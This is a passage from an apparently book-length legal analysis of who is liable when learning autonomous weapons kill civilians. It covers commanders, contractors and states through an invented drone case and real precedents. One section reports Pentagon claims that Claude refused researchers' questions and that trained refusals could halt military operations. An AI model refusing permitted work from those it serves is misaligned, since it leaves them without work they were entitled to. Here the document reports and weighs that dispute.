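Suppose the drones' software sent the commander an automatic warning when the operator lowered the threshold, but he did not open it. He would probably be liable under either standard. In an earlier case about the Čelebići prison camp, the tribunal's appeal judges held that information can put a superior on notice even if he never reads it. The standards lead to different results if the software sent no warning and he never asked anyone to check the settings. He would not be liable under the Blaškić rule, because he would have had no information. Under Article 28, a court could ask whether a competent commander would have ordered such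 checks.

Malik and colleagues cite Blaškić to warn against arguing that a commander who knows what an autonomous system could do should therefore have known what it would do. They quote the judgment's statement that knowing of "any kind of risk, however low" is not enough. The warning is sensible, but the quotation comes from the judges' discussion of officers who order crimes, not of those who fail to prevent them. For orders, the judges required awareness of a substantial likelihood that someone would commit a crime in carrying them out.

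That standard is relevant to the commander in the truck case because he gave an order. It is lower than the certainty that Article 30 seems to require, though higher than a mere possibility. But it, too, refers to a crime by whoever carries out the order, and a machine partly carried out the order there. Prosecutors would therefore do better to treat the drone as the commander's weapon than as the recipient of his order.

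Past experience with weapons that learn in the field may also mislead commanders about whether a particular weapon is safe. In Scherer's invented case, described earlier, a weapon mistakes a civilian house for a snipers' position. A general ordered the weapons into the war, a major assigned this one to a platoon, and a lieutenant told it where to go. All three had given similar orders before without trouble, so their experience would suggest that the weapon was safe. But the danger lay in what this weapon had learned elsewhere, which all three may have been unaware of.

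Weapons that receive the same update between missions avoid part of this problem, because testers need to examine only one copy. The test results are then available before the flight, and an army can require someone to read them.

### How much must a commander do?

A commander who knows of crimes must also act. The ICC's most important decision on this duty concerned Jean-Pierre Bemba, a Congolese politician and militia leader. In 2002 and 2003 he sent troops to the Central African Republic, where they murdered, raped and looted. The trial judges convicted him under Article 28 in 2016 and sentenced him to 18 years in prison. Two years later, the appeal judges acquitted him by three votes to two.

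The majority thought the trial judges had assessed Bemba's measures unfairly. He had set up inquiries and written to a United Nations official, and the majority accepted that a commander in another country had limited power to investigate. They held that a commander does not have to take every conceivable measure and may consider how a measure would affect his operations. Prosecutors cannot simply list, with hindsight, what he could have done. The two dissenting judges would have upheld the conviction.

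In the variation with the hostile operator, the commander might suspend her, restore the threshold and report her to the military police. After Bemba, that would probably be enough, even though grounding every drone would be safer. If rockets were still falling on his own troops, he could argue that grounding the drones would lead to more deaths.

However, the judgment does not necessarily help commanders who use software. Bemba's distance from his troops limited what he could do, but a commander can change software settings from far away. A technician might need only ten minutes to lock the threshold so that no operator can change it alone. A commander who fails to take such an easy measure will find it harder to explain why.

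Judges in the Bemba case also disagreed about the fifth element, the link between the superior's failure and the crime. According to Saxon, the judges who confirmed the charges in 2009 required only that Bemba's omission had increased the risk of the crimes. Leaving a threshold unlocked would easily satisfy that test.

### Three versions of the truck case

Three versions of the original situation, in which no subordinate wanted to harm anyone, differ only in what the commander knew. In the first, the contractor tests the overnight update and finds that the updated weapon mistakes 5% of farm trucks for launchers. A tester phones the commander to tell him, and he launches anyway. In the second, the same result is in a test report that he does not read. In the third, he does everything required, like the careful commander in the previous chapter.

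| | He was warned | He skipped the report | He did everything required |
|---|---|---|---|
| Perpetrator under the Rome Statute | Only if he was practically certain that civilians would die | Probably not | No |
| Perpetrator if recklessness is enough | Probably | Only if he suspected a danger | No |
| Command responsibility for the drone | No | No | No |
| Military discipline | Yes | Yes | No grounds |

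Even the warned commander would not be an easy case for the ICC. In the sector with 10 launchers and 1,000 trucks, a false-alarm rate of 5% means that 84% of all alarms are false. If he sends one drone and it attacks after the first alarm, the chance that it hits a truck is therefore about 84%. That is very likely, but "will occur" suggests something closer to certainty. If he sends five drones and their alarms are independent, then

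chance of hitting at least one truck = 1 − 0.16^5 ≈ 99.99%

He would now be practically certain that a truck would be hit, although each launch is no more dangerous than before. Whether he is convicted could depend on whether the judges treated the five launches as one attack or five. It would be strange if a commander could avoid conviction by signing five separate orders.

Prosecutors could also charge him with launching an attack knowing that it would cause excessive civilian harm. If he sends enough drones to attack after every alarm, they will hit 9.5 launchers and 50 trucks on average. With two people in each truck, 100 civilians would die, more than ten for each launcher. Under the Rome Statute, the harm must be "clearly excessive" compared with the expected military advantage, while the protocol requires only that it be excessive. His lawyers would probably argue that this rule protects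 people near a target, not people whom the weapon mistakes for one. That argument is weak if he had the error rate in front of him when he gave the order.

The commander who skipped the report best illustrates the problem with the current law. He did not know about the 5%, so he lacked knowledge under Article 30. If he left the report unread because he suspected bad news, a court might call him reckless under the Galić definition. If he was just busy, he was negligent. He would meet the less demanding "should have known" standard, but prosecutors could not use it against him because it belongs to command responsibility, which requires a crime by a subordinate.

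He might also claim that reading test reports was not his job. Bo and colleagues accept that no one person can know everything in a modern army, and that users of a weapon may assume that others have developed and tested it in good faith. They also say that users can learn what they need to know from the legal review and the weapon's manual, and that departing from these documents can help to prove knowledge or intent. In the truck case, however, both documents described an earlier version of the recogniser. The ICRC's *Three lessons on the regulation of autonomous weapons systems to ensure accountability* (2023) called on the UN's expert group to clarify what users should be able to foresee and do. An obvious rule would be that nobody may launch a version without reading its test results.

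The careful commander is innocent on either route, and he should be. But if he launches the same version over farmland again after the first strike, he knows that it can mistake irrigation pipes for launch tubes, and his case is then close to the warned commander's.

If the contractor has retrained the recogniser since the accident, the commander has a new excuse: he can say he thought the fault was gone. He may have believed this, and may have had good reasons to. But unless the new version has been tested on trucks with pipes, he can only hope the fault is gone. If a court accepted this excuse, a commander could disregard what he had learned from the previous accident every time the system was updated.

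### The hospital in Kunduz

Learning does not explain all of this leniency. On 3 October 2015, an American AC-130 gunship fired on a hospital in Kunduz, Afghanistan, for about half an hour. People, rather than a learned recogniser, chose the target. Médecins Sans Frontières (MSF), the medical charity that ran the hospital, counted 42 dead.

According to the US military's investigation, which Central Command published in April 2016, the crew was looking for a building about 400 metres away that the Taliban had seized. The aircraft had taken off early, without the usual briefing or a list of protected sites on board, and its data links failed. After it moved away from its planned position to avoid a suspected missile, the target's coordinates led the crew to an open field. They searched for a building that matched a description from Afghan forces and settled on the hospital. Headquarters had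 the hospital's coordinates but did not stop the attack in time.

The investigators concluded that some of those involved had broken the rules of engagement and the law of armed conflict. Sixteen people, including a general, received administrative or disciplinary punishments, such as removal from command or letters of reprimand, but none faced a criminal trial. The head of Central Command, General Joseph Votel, said the term "war crime" is usually reserved for intentional acts. MSF rejected this outcome and demanded an independent investigation.

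At Kunduz, as in the truck case, nobody seems to have intended to kill civilians. This weakens the claim, which Human Rights Watch and Crootof make in different forms, that autonomous weapons create a gap in criminal responsibility. That gap already existed, because the law of war crimes deals mainly with intent, and most fatal mistakes are unintentional. If the court's standard had included recklessness, prosecutors could at least have examined whether anyone recognised the danger of firing at a building whose coordinates did not match.

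Human Rights Watch could reply that Kunduz involved an unusual series of failures, whereas an army with thousands of autonomous weapons might produce such deaths routinely. A rule that excuses rare accidents is harder to defend when the accidents are a predictable result of how the army fights. This is a good reply, but it depends on how often the deaths occur, so it applies to any weapon with a high enough error rate. Crootof herself proposes making states responsible for what she calls "war torts", which falls under compensation.

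Learning does make it harder to find someone to punish. The investigators in Kunduz could connect the deaths to specific human errors: a missing briefing, an unloaded list, a misidentified building. Each departed from what trained people were supposed to do, so the army could at least discipline someone. In the careful version of the truck case, there may be no such departure. The error would then lie in parameters that nobody chose individually, and the army would have no one to reprimand.

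Learning can also make prosecution easier. Testing a recogniser produces a figure for how likely it is to mistake a civilian building for a military target. Nobody could have given the commander in Kunduz such a figure for his gunship's crew, who mistook a hospital for an enemy base. If a commander received the figure, prosecutors can prove what risk he knew about much more precisely than they usually can with human subordinates. An army might then be tempted to avoid the tests or withhold the results, which is another reason to require both the tests and the sharing of results with commanders.

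### Operators and military discipline

An operator can also be a perpetrator, and the same mental elements apply to her. She often has less information and less time than the commander. Bo and colleagues note that automation bias, complicated displays and opaque software may keep users from noticing a risk, which makes even negligence hard to prove. If the operator in the truck case launched the drone under a valid order, with no warning about the update, there is little basis for punishing her.

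Bo and colleagues report that some states treat certain negligent war crimes as criminal offences, while others use administrative or disciplinary measures. In the United States, ordinary military law on negligent killing could cover some conduct in war. But combatants are immune from domestic prosecution for violence that complies with IHL, so prosecutors may first have to show that the attack violated IHL.

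Discipline is the most realistic response to the commander who skipped the test report. The army needs to prove only that he had a duty to read the report and didn't, not that he foresaw a particular farmer's death. It can define such duties precisely. For example, it can forbid flights without a test of the current version, threshold changes by one person alone, and a second flight after a false alarm until someone has examined the cause. An officer who breaks one of these rules can lose his command even if the drone hits no one, so the army can act before anyone is killed.

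The weakness of military discipline is that the army judges its own people and may prefer a reprimand even when the facts would support a trial. The punishments after Kunduz were light for an attack that killed 42 people, and MSF had no say in them. Discipline can also turn junior staff into a "moral crumple zone", blamed for failures they had little control over, so the rules would have to name the officer who sets the testing schedule as well as the one who launches the drone.

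## Can the manufacturer be held liable?

An army can discipline its own officers, but not the contractor's programmer or the manager who refused to wait for more footage. A civil court could order their company to pay compensation, on less proof than a criminal court requires. In the invented truck case, relatives of the four people killed would not have to show that anyone at the company wanted to harm civilians. Their claim might still fail, because American law shields many military suppliers and European law may not cover a weapon used abroad.

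### What counts as a defect

A product has a *design defect* if it is unreasonably dangerous even when the manufacturer builds it as planned. American courts often ask whether a reasonable alternative design would have prevented the harm. The relatives could propose a recogniser that blocks an attack when a vehicle appears at an angle missing from the training data.

A claim for *failure to warn* concerns what the maker told its customers. Warning the farmer would have been useless, but if the maker had told the army that the new footage contained hardly any farm trucks, the army might have kept the drone out of farmland.

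*Negligence* is a lack of reasonable care. In 1947 the American judge Learned Hand put the test as a formula, in which a person is negligent for omitting a precaution if

cost of the precaution < probability of the harm × size of the harm

Suppose that one more night of collecting footage and testing would have cost $30,000 and cut the chance of such a strike during the following week from 6% to 1%. If a court values the harm at $8 million, the precaution would have reduced the expected harm by (0.06 − 0.01) × $8,000,000 = $400,000. That is more than the $30,000 cost, so omitting the precaution looks negligent. But the launchers would have kept firing that night. If the delay would have led to more deaths than it prevented, loading the update was reasonable.

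Learning complicates these claims because product law traditionally requires that the defect existed when the product left the seller. The drone in the truck case may have left the factory with a recogniser that would have ignored the farm truck. If so, the relatives would have to argue that the overnight update was a separate delivery. If the drone had instead learned in the field, there would be no later delivery, and they would have to argue that the original design was defective because it let the weapon change what it attacks without anyone checking.

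It can also be unclear who caused the defect. Suppose army technicians had retrained the system with the army's footage and the contractor's software. Investigators could repeat the training with more truck footage, as they did in an earlier chapter, and show that the missing footage caused the mistake. They would still not know whether the army was at fault for not noticing the shortage, the contractor was at fault for not building software that rejects such unbalanced footage, or both were.

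### The Boyle defence

In 1983 an American military helicopter crashed into the sea during an exercise. The co-pilot, David Boyle, survived the impact but could not get out and drowned. His father sued the manufacturer, partly because the escape hatch opened outward and water pressure held it shut. A jury awarded him $725,000.

The case led to the main defence for American military suppliers, which comes from the U.S. Supreme Court's *Boyle v. United Technologies Corp* (1988). By five votes to four, the judges held that a supplier is not liable under state law for a design defect in military equipment if:

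1. the government approved reasonably precise specifications;
2. the equipment conformed to them;
3. the supplier warned the government about dangers that the supplier knew of and the government did not.

The majority reasoned that officials choosing a military design weigh safety against combat effectiveness, and that Congress did not want courts to second-guess those choices. Suppliers would also pass the cost of lawsuits on to the government through higher prices. The defence applies to claims by civilians as well as soldiers, and the majority gave the example of a neighbour who sues the maker of a fighter jet over engine noise.

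The defence has limits. If an official orders stock helicopters by model number, the government has no particular interest in which way their hatches open. If it orders an air conditioner and specifies only the cooling capacity, the maker can meet the contract and still include a safety feature that state law requires.

Suppose the army in the truck case is American, and its contract requires the recogniser to find 95% of launchers and mistake at most 1% of trucks for launchers. This contract resembles the air conditioner order, because the army has specified a result and left the training to the contractor. The contractor could have added truck footage without breaking the contract, so the defence would probably fail.

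The army could instead approve each exact version of the recogniser. An officer would sign for a file of 50 million parameters, and the drone would carry an identical copy. No specification could be more precise, but the U.S. Supreme Court wanted to make sure that a government officer had considered the disputed feature, and nobody can tell from a list of numbers whether a recogniser will confuse irrigation pipes with launch tubes. The contractor's position would be much stronger if the officer had seen the results for farm trucks and accepted the error rate. In the truck case, no officer had done this for the overnight version.

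Conformity is easier to judge for learned behaviour when the specification sets a maximum error rate. A recogniser that misidentifies 1% of trucks conforms to a 1% limit, even if the farmer's truck is one of them. If the update raised the rate to 5%, the recogniser no longer conforms and the contractor loses the defence.

The supplier has to disclose the dangers it knows about, which for a recogniser would include failed tests, gaps in the training data and any loss of ability since the last version. The programmer's message asking for more footage of civilian vehicles would be good evidence that the contractor knew of a gap. The judges included this duty because suppliers could otherwise benefit from hiding risks. However, the duty covers only what a supplier knows, so a company that runs no tests has less to disclose. An army can deal with this by requiring in the contract that the supplier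 test each version.

The defence can still protect manufacturers of conventional equipment. Mondaq's *the ninth circuit upholds dismissal of marine helicopter crash suit* describes a case in which it protected the makers of an Osprey aircraft that crashed after its engine took in sand. *The Dual-Use AI Boom* predicts significant litigation over how the defence applies to AI systems.

### Iran Air Flight 655

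On 3 July 1988 the American cruiser *Vincennes*, which was fighting Iranian gunboats, mistook an Iranian airliner for a fighter and shot it down over the Persian Gulf, killing all 290 people on board. Relatives of some of the dead sued the United States for negligence. They also sued several companies, blaming the misidentification on design defects in the ship's Aegis combat system.

In *Koohi v. United States* (1992), the Ninth Circuit, a federal appeals court, rejected both claims. The Federal Tort Claims Act lets people sue the American government for the carelessness of its employees, but it excludes claims arising from "combatant activities" in time of war. The judges held that this *combatant activities exception* also blocks claims against the makers of a warship's weapons, because nobody owes a duty of reasonable care to the people an authorised attack is aimed at. The exception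 applied even though the crew had attacked the wrong aircraft.

The court therefore never decided whether Aegis was defective. The relatives would have struggled to prove that it was, because the US Navy's investigation found that Aegis had correctly recorded the airliner climbing while crew members reported that it was descending. They could have argued that a display is badly designed if a frightened crew misreads it. They would also have had to identify the right company. In *Nejad v. United States*, a separate suit in U.S. District Court, the families of four passengers named 12 defence contractors as defendants.

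*Koohi* is the closest precedent for the truck case, and it favours the contractor. The relatives could point out that the judges relied partly on the circumstances of the flight. The airliner had taken off from an airport that the Iranian military also used, it was near a battle, and its crew had not told the *Vincennes* that it was civilian. A farmer, unlike an airliner's crew, has no way to tell a drone that the truck is civilian.

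The Ninth Circuit also gave reasons for the exception that fit soldiers better than software companies. The court said Congress did not want troops to be overly cautious in combat or to worry about lawsuits when making life-or-death decisions. A programmer retraining a recogniser in an office is not in combat, and more caution might have saved four people. But the army may have needed the update by morning, and a company that feared lawsuits might have delivered it too late.

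### Hencely v. Fluor

The U.S. Supreme Court changed the American rules on 22 April 2026 in *Hencely v. Fluor Corp*. The case concerned a suicide bombing by a subcontractor's employee and involved neither AI nor a defective product. Fluor was a logistics contractor at Bagram Airfield, an American base in Afghanistan. A military programme called "Afghan First" required contractors to hire as many Afghans as possible, and a Fluor subcontractor hired Ahmad Nayeb. The military had approved him despite knowing of his past involvement with the Taliban. In 2016 Nayeb set off a suicide vest that killed five people and wounded 17. Winston Hencely, a 20-year-old soldier who had tried to question him, suffered a fractured skull and brain injuries.

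The army's investigation mainly blamed Fluor. Fluor's supervisors had let Nayeb borrow tools he did not need for his job, which he used to build the bomb. They had also failed to escort him off the base after his shift, so he could move around unnoticed for nearly an hour. Hencely sued Fluor for negligence under South Carolina law. A lower court blocked the suit, holding that nobody could bring such claims against a contractor that took part in combatant activities under military command, even if the contractor had disobeyed the military.

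The judges reversed that decision by six votes to three. Justice Clarence Thomas wrote that neither the Constitution nor any statute blocked the suit, and that *Boyle* protects a contractor only if the government told it to do what it is being sued for. The military had told Fluor to hire Afghans, but had not told it to leave Nayeb unsupervised. Thomas also cited cases from 1804 and 1852 in which American officers had to pay for property they had seized during hostilities.

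Justice Samuel Alito, joined by Chief Justice John Roberts and Justice Brett Kavanaugh, dissented. He argued that the Constitution gives the federal government sole power over war, so state law should not apply to decisions about how to secure a base in a war zone. Fluor would defend itself by blaming the army for approving Nayeb, and a jury might then have to judge the army's strategy. The parties could demand secret documents and question commanders. The trial court might even have to apply Afghan law, because the injury happened in Afghanistan. Alito added that if Fluor and the army were both at fault, Fluor might have to pay all the damages, since the army is immune.

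His worry about secrets applies even more to a learning weapon. The evidence in the truck case would include the recogniser, its training footage and the army's test results, all of which an enemy would want to see. That justifies protecting particular documents, but not blocking a suit that a court could decide from a contract and a few of the company's own messages.

*Hencely* probably matters most for maintenance and updates, which are services like Fluor's. If the contract requires the contractor to test every new version and the contractor skips a test, it has departed from the army's instructions, as Fluor did. If an officer instead orders the contractor to load the new version untested, that decision is the army's, and federal law would probably still block the claim.

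*Hencely*'s effect on weapons makers is less clear. The judges did not mention *Koohi*. The relatives of the dead could argue that a company's poor choice of footage is not the military's decision, so the combatant activities exception should no longer protect the company. The contractor could reply that Hencely was an American soldier injured by the enemy, while *Koohi* concerns people whom American forces attack. *Hencely* creates no duty of care towards those people. Lower courts could reasonably accept either argument.

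Lawyers for contractors also disagree about the decision's effect, according to Bloomberg Law's *Battlefield Contractors Confront Risks After High Court Ruling* (2026). Robert Wagman said it "does not change anything", because contractors can still claim immunity in some cases. Alex Sarria called the new standard "unworkable", because the military asks contractors for support with almost everything but does not always tell them how to provide it. His description fits the retraining in the truck case well.

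Congress could settle the matter. In an August 2026 briefing on *Hencely*, the Congressional Research Service lists options that include restoring the broader protection and removing contractors from the exception altogether. It also notes that the decision overturned the tests several other appeals courts had used.

### European product law

The European Union's Product Liability Directive (2024/2853) is much more explicit about learning. It treats software as a product, whether a company sells it separately or inside a drone. Victims must prove the defect, the damage and the causal link between them, but not negligence. A product is defective if it lacks the safety that people are entitled to expect or that the law requires, and courts must consider how any ability to keep learning after sale affects its safety. The preamble adds that a manufacturer who designs a product that can develop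 unexpected behaviour should remain liable for harm caused by that behaviour.

The directive also changes the date at which courts look for a defect. A manufacturer can normally escape liability by showing that the defect probably did not exist when the product went on sale. This defence fails if the defect comes from an update, or the lack of a necessary one, within the manufacturer's control. A manufacturer has control if it carries out or permits a change, or is merely able to supply updates. In the truck case, the contractor therefore could not escape liability by showing that the drone was safe when the army bought it.

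| Who last changed the recogniser? | Likely position of the contractor |
|---|---|
| The contractor, overnight | Liable if the update made the drone defective |
| Army technicians, with the contractor's consent | Probably still in control, so liable for a resulting defect |
| Army technicians, against the contractor's instructions | Can argue that the change was outside its control |
| The drone itself, during a flight | Probably liable if the design allowed dangerous learning |

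A contractor can still defend itself by proving that nobody could have discovered the defect with the scientific and technical knowledge of the time, although member states may restrict this defence. This defence would be weak in the truck case, since a test with pictures of farm trucks might have revealed the fault in minutes. If a case is so technical that victims would have excessive difficulty proving the defect, courts can presume it once they show that it is likely. Courts can also order the company to disclose evidence, and must presume a defect if it refuses. The directive has no equivalent of the Boyle defence. It excuses defects that result from legal requirements, which is narrower than following a customer's specifications.

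These rules cover products that reach the EU market or enter service after 9 December 2026, the date by which member states must apply them. A 1985 directive governs older products. An old drone may count as newly supplied if an update substantially modifies it. It is doubtful whether nightly retraining that the designers had planned from the start would count as such a modification.

The directive does not exclude military products, and it gives a claim to any natural person, whatever their nationality. But foreign victims face two other obstacles. First, the product must have been on the EU market or in service there, so a drone that a European company sells directly to an army outside the EU may not qualify. Second, European courts must decide which country's law applies. Under the Rome II regulation, they look first to the law of the country where the victim lives, if the product was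 on sale there. A drone that a European army took to a distant war probably was not on sale in the victim's country, so the relatives' lawyers would have to argue for the law of the manufacturer's country, while the contractor would argue for the law of the place where the farmer died.

Even if the directive applies, a court has to decide how safe people can expect a weapon to be. The contractor could argue that drones are supposed to destroy vehicles. The relatives could reply that the public expects a drone designed to hunt launchers to leave farm trucks alone. The relatives' argument is better, but it does not settle how many errors are acceptable.

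The EU's AI Act would not help the relatives much. Under the Product Liability Directive, a court must presume that a product is defective if it breaks mandatory safety rules meant to prevent the harm in question. But the AI Act's safety requirements for high-risk systems do not apply to AI that companies supply, or armies use, exclusively for military, defence or national security purposes, so the relatives could not use a breach of the Act to trigger this presumption.

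### Can a programmer go to prison?

The company pays compensation, but prosecutors could also investigate its staff. Contrario ICL's *Code of War* (2026) examines who is responsible under international criminal law when private companies shape the conditions for using force "upstream". The International Criminal Court can try only natural persons, so it could try a programmer or a manager but not the company itself.

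Liability would be easiest to establish if the programmer intended the harm. If someone paid the programmer to label the villagers' trucks as launchers in the training footage, the programmer would be using the drone to attack civilians, and it would matter little that an unsuspecting operator launched it. The work would also be connected with an armed conflict, because the retraining took place during the war and for use in it. A programmer who wrote such software in peacetime might argue that no such connection existed.

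In the original version of the truck case, the programmer wanted more footage of civilian vehicles, which is close to the opposite of intending to harm civilians. Prosecutors could not easily treat the programmer as an accomplice either, because an accomplice must help someone else commit a crime, and if the commander is innocent, there may be no crime. Even if he is guilty, the Rome Statute requires an accomplice to act "for the purpose of facilitating" the crime, which many lawyers take to require more than knowledge of the crime.

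Other courts have accepted knowledge as enough for liability. In 1946 a British military court in Hamburg convicted Bruno Tesch, whose firm had supplied the poison gas Zyklon B to Auschwitz, and his deputy, Karl Weinbacher, because they knew that the SS was using it to kill people. It acquitted the firm's technician, Joachim Drosihn, after hearing that his junior position gave him no power to influence or stop the deliveries. These crimes are in no way comparable to a recognition error, but the distinction between the defendants can also be applied to a manufacturer's staff. A manager who refuses a programmer's request for more time has a great deal of influence over the delivery, and the programmer has little.

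National law on negligent killing may go further, since a civilian programmer does not have a soldier's immunity for lawful acts of war. But prosecutors would have to prove that the individual programmer's carelessness caused the deaths, and the commander's decision to send the drone into farmland came between the two. They would probably also need evidence from an army that has reasons to withhold it.

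### Contracts and indemnities

Suppliers and armies can agree in advance who will pay. In an *indemnity*, one party promises to cover the other's losses from certain claims. David Panzer, a lawyer for contractors, told Bloomberg Law that after *Hencely* they may demand indemnities from the government. Otherwise, he said, they will have to raise their prices to cover any risk that immunity or insurance does not. For example, a contractor that expects a 2% chance each year of a $10 million judgment would add $200,000 a year, before legal fees. A 1958 American law already allows the government to indemnify contractors against unusually hazardous risks.

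An indemnity doesn't take away the relatives' claim, and it may help them by ensuring that somebody can pay. But it also gives the contractor less reason to be careful. An army could limit this effect by refusing to cover losses from untested updates.

After *Hencely*, the wording of a contract can also determine whether outsiders have a claim, because they must show a difference between what the government wanted and what the company did. If the contract requires the company to test every version with 3,000 pictures of civilian vehicles, claimants can cite a failure to do so. A contractor that wants protection will prefer to have an army officer approve each version. This approval is useful if the officer reads the test results, but if nobody reads them, it mainly protects the company.

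### The dispute between Anthropic and the Pentagon

A supplier may also try to control how an army uses its software. Anthropic signed a $200 million contract with the Pentagon in July 2025. According to Press Rundown's *U.S. appeals court upholds Pentagon’s supply chain risk designation of Anthropic* (2026), the company wanted assurances that nobody would use its model Claude for fully autonomous weapons or for mass surveillance in the United States. The Pentagon wanted access for all lawful purposes. Business Law Today's *When Deft Hands Are Needed* notes that the disagreement began within five months of an official guide to acquiring intellectual property rights in military AI, and revealed a "conflicted" Pentagon strategy.

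After negotiations failed, the Pentagon designated Anthropic a supply chain risk on 3 March 2026 under two laws that let it keep the company's products out of military contracts. Anthropic sued in two courts, saying the government was punishing it for its public statements about AI safety.

In August a federal court in California found one designation invalid under its statute and an unconstitutional act of retaliation, according to Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer's *Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld* (2026). That statute concerns sabotage by an "adversary". But on 25 September an appeals court in Washington upheld the other designation by two votes to one. Mondaq's *D.C. Circuit Upholds Exclusion Of Anthropic From DOW Supply Chain Under FASCSA* explains that the law behind this designation covers risks from "any person", so the majority did not require a hostile motive. The majority also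 found that the Pentagon had acted because Anthropic refused a contract term, not because of the company's public advocacy. The dissenting judge thought the law did require malicious intent, according to Steptoe's *D.C. Circuit Clarifies Scope Of Department Of War’s Exclusion Authority Under FASCSA* (2026).

The Pentagon's evidence was that Claude had refused to answer researchers' questions at one agency, and that Anthropic had said a possible operation would violate its terms of use. Officials feared that people could die if the model refused to cooperate during an operation. Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer, a law firm critical of the ruling, points out that Anthropic later resolved the refusals and that the government dropped its claim that the company could manipulate the model after deployment. The majority thought it was enough that Anthropic trained the model and could in theory supply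 updates.

By mid-November Anthropic had challenged the appeals court's ruling. The designation the court upheld remained in force, while the California court's injunction blocked the other. The National Law Review's *D.C. Circuit Upholds Anthropic FASCSA Designation* advises military contractors to treat the surviving designation's restrictions as active, and warns that the government could use the same power against other American companies whose own restrictions conflict with its needs.

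Both sides had a reasonable concern. A commander must know whether software will work when he needs it, and a refusal trained into a model can surprise him in the middle of an operation. A supplier may know better than its customer where a model is unreliable, and may not want to take part in some lawful uses. An army can plan around a restriction in the contract more easily than a trained refusal, because officers can read the contract beforehand. Küsters and Conradie (2026), in *How to Prevent the “Guernica of AI”*, side largely with the company and argue that the Pentagon treated safety limits as ideological interference when they were a way of governing the technology.

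The same report claims it is "increasingly certain" that Claude, working within Maven, identified the school in Minab as a target. The conflicting accounts of Claude's role do not support that confidence. Anyone suing Anthropic over the strike would first have to prove that Claude's output contributed to it.

A manufacturer's control over how its product is used can make it more or less likely to be held liable. A supplier that forbids fully autonomous weapons can say that an army that builds one has misused the product. One that agrees to all lawful uses will find this harder to argue, but it can say that the army made the decision. The Washington court accepted that a company's training can constrain military operations long after delivery. That reasoning could also help future claimants, because if training can have this effect, a manufacturer can hardly claim that it has no influence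 over what its software does in the field. But the court was judging a security risk, and influence alone does not prove a defect or negligence.

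## What does the state owe the victims?

If a court finds that the contractor owes nothing, the relatives of the four people killed in the hypothetical truck case can still seek compensation from the state that sent the drone. A claim against a state does not require proof that any individual was guilty. But international law rarely lets victims bring such a claim themselves, and a state whose army was careful may not have broken any rule.

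### Why the attack counts as the state's own

The basic rules are in articles on state responsibility that the UN's International Law Commission completed in 2001. The articles are not a treaty, but they largely match customary law, which binds states because they generally follow it and accept it as law. Responsibility has two elements:

state responsibility = conduct attributable to the state + breach of an international obligation

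Under Article 4, the conduct of a state's organs, including its army, is the conduct of the state. The state is responsible even when soldiers exceed their orders, so it can hardly avoid responsibility by showing that a recogniser did something unexpected.

The drone's actions are still attributable to the state even if the drone learns, because it is the army's equipment and the army launched it. Malik and colleagues make the same point about autonomous cyber weapons, and warn against relying instead on Article 8, which covers private groups acting under a state's direction or control. In 1986 the International Court of Justice (ICJ), which hears disputes between states, held that the United States was not responsible for everything the Contra rebels did in Nicaragua, although it had financed and equipped them and helped select their targets. That demanding test of control does not apply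 to an army's own drone.

The relatives would complain about the attack, which is attributable to the state. The contractor's overnight retraining may not be attributable to the state, because the contractor is a private company. Attribution of the attack would be harder to prove if the contractor's employees had flown the drone themselves.

### Is an honest mistake a breach?

The law of state responsibility does not generally require fault, so whether carelessness matters depends on the rule the state may have broken. In a chapter of *Responsible Use of AI in Military Systems*, the lawyer Diego Mauri points out that several rules of IHL require only reasonable effort. Attackers must take "constant care" to spare civilians and do "everything feasible" to verify their targets, so an army can kill civilians by mistake without breaking these rules.

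The state would probably be in breach in the reckless version of the truck case, where the commander sent an untested update over farmland. The Eritrea–Ethiopia Claims Commission, which the two countries set up after their war, decided a comparable case in 2004. Eritrean aircraft sent to bomb an airport had dropped cluster bombs on a neighbourhood in the Ethiopian town of Mekele, hitting a school. The commission held Eritrea liable for failing to take all feasible precautions, partly because the pilots and the people who programmed the aircraft's computers were so inexperienced. It did not find that Eritrea had aimed at civilians.

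A state's responsibility is harder to establish when it took care to avoid the harm. Mauri argues that an "honest and reasonable" mistake is not a breach. In 2005 the Eritrea-Ethiopia Claims Commission rejected a claim over Ethiopian air raids on Eritrean civilian sites and referred to "regrettable errors of targeting and of delivery". After an American drone killed ten civilians in Kabul in August 2021, seven of them children, the Pentagon likewise called the strike an "honest mistake".

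A stricter reading starts from the rule of distinction in Article 48 of Additional Protocol I, which requires armies to direct their operations only against military objectives and does not add "where feasible". A farm truck is not a military objective, so on this reading the attack was a breach whatever the army believed, and how careful it was matters only for punishment. State practice favours Mauri's view, although some of it consists of governments excusing their own conduct.

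His view fits a soldier's mistake better than a recogniser's. A court can ask whether a soldier's belief about a truck was reasonable, but nobody had looked at the farmer's truck, and the army had only an estimate of how often the recogniser was wrong. If the army expected about five false alarms over the whole war, as in the earlier calculation, it expected to hit some trucks by mistake, even though it did not know which ones.

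Mauri also thinks investigators must be able to examine the system to learn whether an error came from a malfunction people should have noticed or was a "false positive" nobody could reasonably have prevented. If the explosion and the next update have destroyed the records, the relatives may never learn which it was.

The victims could avoid the dispute if the war itself was illegal. *The Humanization of War Reparations* describes a state's duty to make reparation for an unlawful use of force as uncontroversial, although the extent of this duty is disputed. After Iraq invaded Kuwait in 1990, a UN commission paid about $52 billion from Iraqi oil revenue to some 1.5 million claimants, who did not have to show that a particular attack had violated IHL. If the army in the truck case belongs to an aggressor, the state may owe the victims reparation however careful the army was with the drone.

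### Five routes to compensation

A state that breaches international law owes full reparation, but traditionally owes it to another state. Reisman (2013), in *Compensating Collateral Damage in Elective International Conflict*, calls compensation in the law of war "depersonalized", because the law treats an injury to a person as an injury to that person's state. Victims' relatives therefore have to find a body that will hear their claim.

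Victims could begin by suing in the courts of the state that launched the drone. Abdul Hanan, an Afghan, tried this in Germany. In September 2009 a German colonel called in an air strike on two fuel tankers that the Taliban had seized near Kunduz. The strike killed perhaps a hundred people, including Hanan's sons, aged 12 and 8, and villagers who had come to collect fuel. In 2016 Germany's Federal Court of Justice rejected his claim, ruling that the country's law on compensation for official wrongdoing did not cover combat abroad. It added that the colonel had done what he could to check for civilians. The Constitutional Court later doubted that the law excluded combat abroad, but let the result stand.

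Other national courts have been more open to victims' claims. In 2022 a Dutch court held the Netherlands liable for bombing a walled compound in Chora, Afghanistan, in 2007, because the government had not sufficiently shown why its forces took the compound for a military target. A state that overwrites its recognisers every night could be held liable for the same reason. In the United States, the combatant activities exception described in the previous chapter would probably end such a case early.

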